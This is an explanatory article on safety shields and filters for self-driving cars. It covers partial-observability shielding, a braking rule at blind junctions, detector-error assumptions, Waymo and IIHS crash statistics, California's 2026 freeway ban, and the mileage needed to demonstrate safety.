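A mechanical fault can exceed any such value. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis over several months. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off, not because of an error in the driving software.

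### Road users hidden from view

Ordinary shields assume that the car knows the current state of traffic. Carr, Jansen and colleagues removed this assumption in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their agent receives observations instead of the state, and a known observation model specifies which observations each state can produce.

Their shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states consistent with the observations and actions so far. Suppose a parked van hides three cells of a cycle lane, and any cyclist behind it moves forward one cell per step. When the car arrives, there may be no cyclist or one in any of the three cells. If nobody has emerged after three steps and nobody else can have entered, the shield can rule out a cyclist. Until then, it allows an action only if the car can stay safe in every remaining case.

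Carr and colleagues use the result that only the set of possible states matters, not their probabilities. Engineers therefore need to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. The model may include transitions that never occur in reality if the specification only forbids unsafe states, but the list of transitions must be exact if the agent also has to reach a goal.

The shields were tested on six small grid puzzles. In one, the agent has to avoid moving robots that it can see only when they are nearby. The table gives the average number of violations across the puzzles for a basic learning algorithm trained for 5,000 episodes. Each episode can have at most one violation.

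| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually after 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield avoided most of the dependence on it that filtered training usually causes, but the agent still committed a few violations. An agent given the belief support without a shield was not safe. In one puzzle, the shield blocked two moves because of what might be out of sight, and the agent scanned to find out more, much as a driver edges forward at a blind junction.

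The zeros confirm that the program works, since the simulated environment had exactly the transitions that the shield assumed. Applying the method to traffic would be much harder, because a model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, and the two-car grid that Cano Córdoba and colleagues used in CARLA already has 1.15 million states.

In *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024) use a simpler method at junctions where buildings block the view. They place an imaginary stationary car at the edge of the nearest hidden area and assume it could pull out at full acceleration. They call their emergency-braking rule a shield. If the other road user has right of way, the automated car brakes at 7 m/s² when it is about to reach the last point at which it can still stop before the conflict.

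The rule has no safety proof. A hidden car may already be moving, which gives the ego vehicle less time to react. If the hidden area ends 10 m from the ego vehicle's path, a stationary car that accelerates at 3 m/s² takes 2.6 s to reach the path, but one driving at 50 km/h takes 0.7 s. As written, the rule also does not apply when another driver fails to yield, or once the ego vehicle is too close to stop, even though braking would still soften the impact.

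Haritz and colleagues tested several drivers in their own simulator, with 30 to 120 cars and as many pedestrians in each two-minute run. They report collisions divided by average speed. Multiplying this figure by the average speed gives almost exactly a whole number for each driver, presumably the number of collisions in the 1,000 runs.

| Driver | Average speed | Implied collisions |
|---|---|---|
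| Rules based on time to collision | 24.2 km/h | 121 |
| Same rules, creeping forward at blind junctions | 21.0 km/h | 51 |
| Accelerates to 50 km/h, with shield | 23.0 km/h | 3 |
| Car-following formula, with shield | 23.0 km/h | 2 |
| Learned policy trained on large road networks, with shield | 19.8 km/h | 2 |
| Learned policy trained on a small road network, with shield | 20.1 km/h | 1 |

The third driver does nothing but accelerate to 50 km/h, yet it had only three collisions, so most of the improvement comes from the braking rule and the information it uses, including the imaginary cars. Haritz and colleagues report that their best policy's collision rate was 61.5% lower than the third driver's, but a difference between one collision and three could easily be chance. They attribute their own designs' remaining collisions to the simulated cars.

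### What a proof can assume about a detector

Some detector errors are much easier to include in a proof than others. If a detector reports every road user's position to within 0.5 m, the filter can enlarge each road user by 0.5 m and keep its guarantee.

A missed pedestrian is harder to handle. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian in one frame out of a thousand, the observation model must allow the reading "clear" when a pedestrian is present. The belief support ignores probabilities, so it still includes the possibility of a pedestrian even after a hundred clear readings in a row. A shield with this model would hardly ever let the car drive past a pavement.

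Engineers can avoid this by assuming that the detector never misses the same person for more than a set number of consecutive frames. With ten frames a second and a limit of five misses, the car may detect a pedestrian half a second late. At 50 km/h, it travels 7 m in that time, and the filter can allow for this as it would for a delayed observation.

The assumption about consecutive misses is hard to justify because the causes of a miss, such as a dark coat or low sun, usually last longer than one frame. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a miss, the probability of six misses in a row would be 10⁻¹², but the true probability could be far higher. Engineers would have to measure how long misses last in the places and weather where the car will drive.

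Wrong classifications cause a similar problem. If the detector identifies a pedestrian as a post, the prediction treats the pedestrian as an object that never moves. The filter could treat every post as a possible pedestrian, but the car would then slow down at every lamp post.

### The behaviour of other drivers

Recorded traffic can show whether drivers stay within the limits that a proof assumes. Esterle and colleagues found, for example, that drivers in merging traffic often do not keep the safe distance.

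Acceleration limits are harder to check because recordings contain positions, and calculating acceleration from positions magnifies errors. At 25 frames a second, an error of 1 cm in a single frame changes the calculated acceleration by 12.5 m/s², more than almost any car can achieve. Analysts therefore smooth the data to reduce false violations of the limit, but too much smoothing can hide real ones, such as a brief moment of very hard braking.

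Even perfect measurements cannot rule out rare violations. If none of 100,000 recorded braking manoeuvres exceeds the limit, the 3/n bound still allows a violation rate of up to 3 in 100,000. If a car encounters one braking vehicle per kilometre, a fleet that drives 400 million km could encounter up to 12,000 violations. Most would be harmless, because harder braking than the filter assumed causes a crash only if the gap is already close to the minimum.

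### Real test vehicles and companies' safety cases

Researchers have also tested filters on real vehicles. Althoff and Dolan ran test drives in Pittsburgh, and Kochdumper and colleagues used a small racing car. Such tests can reveal practical faults that don't appear in a simulator, such as the slow sensor processing that made one research van wait too long at a stop line, but they reveal little about rare failures. Even 1,000 km without a failure would only show, at 95% confidence, that failures happen less than about once per 330 km.

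Companies have driven much farther, but their publications mostly just describe their safety methods. Waymo evaluates each candidate software release against acceptance criteria and prepares a safety case, which it calls a "formal" way to explain how a developer determines that its system is safe enough to drive without a human. "Formal" here means structured and documented. The case combines a description of the system with test methods and results, and it is meant to establish the "absence of unreasonable risk". A safety theorem, by contrast, is proved from stated assumptions, and anyone can check the proof.

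Waymo reconstructed real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software in simulation. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also comes from industry. Its inventors work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They published the formulas, so outsiders can check the reasoning, but they cannot tell from the formulas whether a particular car follows them or whether its cameras measure distances correctly.

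### Injury crashes in a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
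| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. This difference is far too large to be due to chance. The comparison still depends on how Waymo calculates the human rate. For example, Waymo assumes that police reports miss 32% of human injury crashes and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

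The human rate also accounts for where in each city Waymo drives most, but not for the time of day. The comparison covers only surface streets, and none of the cities has much snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using data from 2021 to 2024 that cover about 50 million driverless miles. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers reviewed the reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

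The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. IIHS also considers the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

Waymo's breakdown by type of injury crash is relevant to the assumptions behind safety proofs:

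| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. The figures do not show how often the Waymo was the car in front. If it usually was, most of these crashes would be compatible with legal safety, because the driver behind normally has to keep a safe distance. Proofs of legal safety often exclude being hit from behind by assumption, so a car that met their specification could still be in many such crashes.

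### When the car misjudges the situation

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, as the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present, including on 18 May.

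The California DMV banned Waymo from freeways even though the company had already made corrections and restricted its operations (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions. After the ban, the company also paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

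Waymo says that the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so a specification of "no collision" would have counted those drives as safe. A filter that checks only for collisions would not stop a car from entering a closure if the way through is clear. A rule such as "never enter a closed lane" would help only if the perception system recognised the cones and signs as a closure. Otherwise the filter would evaluate the rule's condition as false and treat the car as compliant.

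Construction zones can also invalidate a filter's predictions. Workers walk across lanes where the model may predict only vehicles, and machines may reverse, a motion that set-based prediction often rules out. A line of patrol cars driving slowly across all lanes looks like ordinary slow traffic unless the system detects that passing is prohibited.

This problem could not have shown up in the fleet's crash statistics, which cover surface streets and leave out cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anything.

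### How many miles rare harms require

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because its cars have not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The number of miles needed depends on how much safer the cars really are. Suppose human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles:

- With no fatal crash at all, a fleet would need 300 million miles to show at 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one.
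- If its true rate is 80% lower, about 600 million miles would probably be enough. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over that distance, and the fleet about one.
- If its true rate is 20% lower, it would need nearly 8 billion miles, because a count of about 62 instead of 77 is only just distinguishable from chance. At 5 million miles a week, that would take 30 years.

The software changes much faster than that. Waymo combines all its releases in one record, which makes the statistics stronger but means that most of the miles come from older versions. At the fleet's average rates, a release that drove 40 million miles before being replaced would have about 27 injury crashes, enough to detect a large deterioration. Even if the rate of serious crashes had doubled, the release would most likely have no more than one, which is too few to detect the change.

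### Why a fleet record is weak evidence for a filter

A low crash rate is evidence about the whole operation, which for Waymo includes the sensors, the driving software, maintenance, the choice of roads, and the staff who give the cars information in response to remote assistance requests. It does not show how much a safety filter contributed, because the filter may have prevented many crashes or the policy may have been safe enough without it.

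Engineers could test whether a safety filter prevents harm by switching it off in half the cars, but this would be irresponsible if they expected the filter to matter. A safer method is to record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it, although the result depends on how the simulated road users react. Counting interventions is not enough, because a cautious filter also blocks many harmless actions.

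A good driving record also cannot prove that the theorem's assumptions hold. A car whose filter assumes the wrong braking limit may drive for years without crashing because no vehicle ahead brakes hard enough to cause a collision while the gap is at its minimum.

Driving data are much more informative about the assumptions themselves. A fleet can record every time a road user leaves the predicted set, the car brakes less strongly than the model expects, or the detector first notices someone at close range. Prebet and colleagues used a monitor to make a similar check in a simulator and found that traffic often departed from the model. On real roads, such violations would be far more common than crashes, so engineers would need far fewer miles to measure their rate and see whether a software update has changed it.
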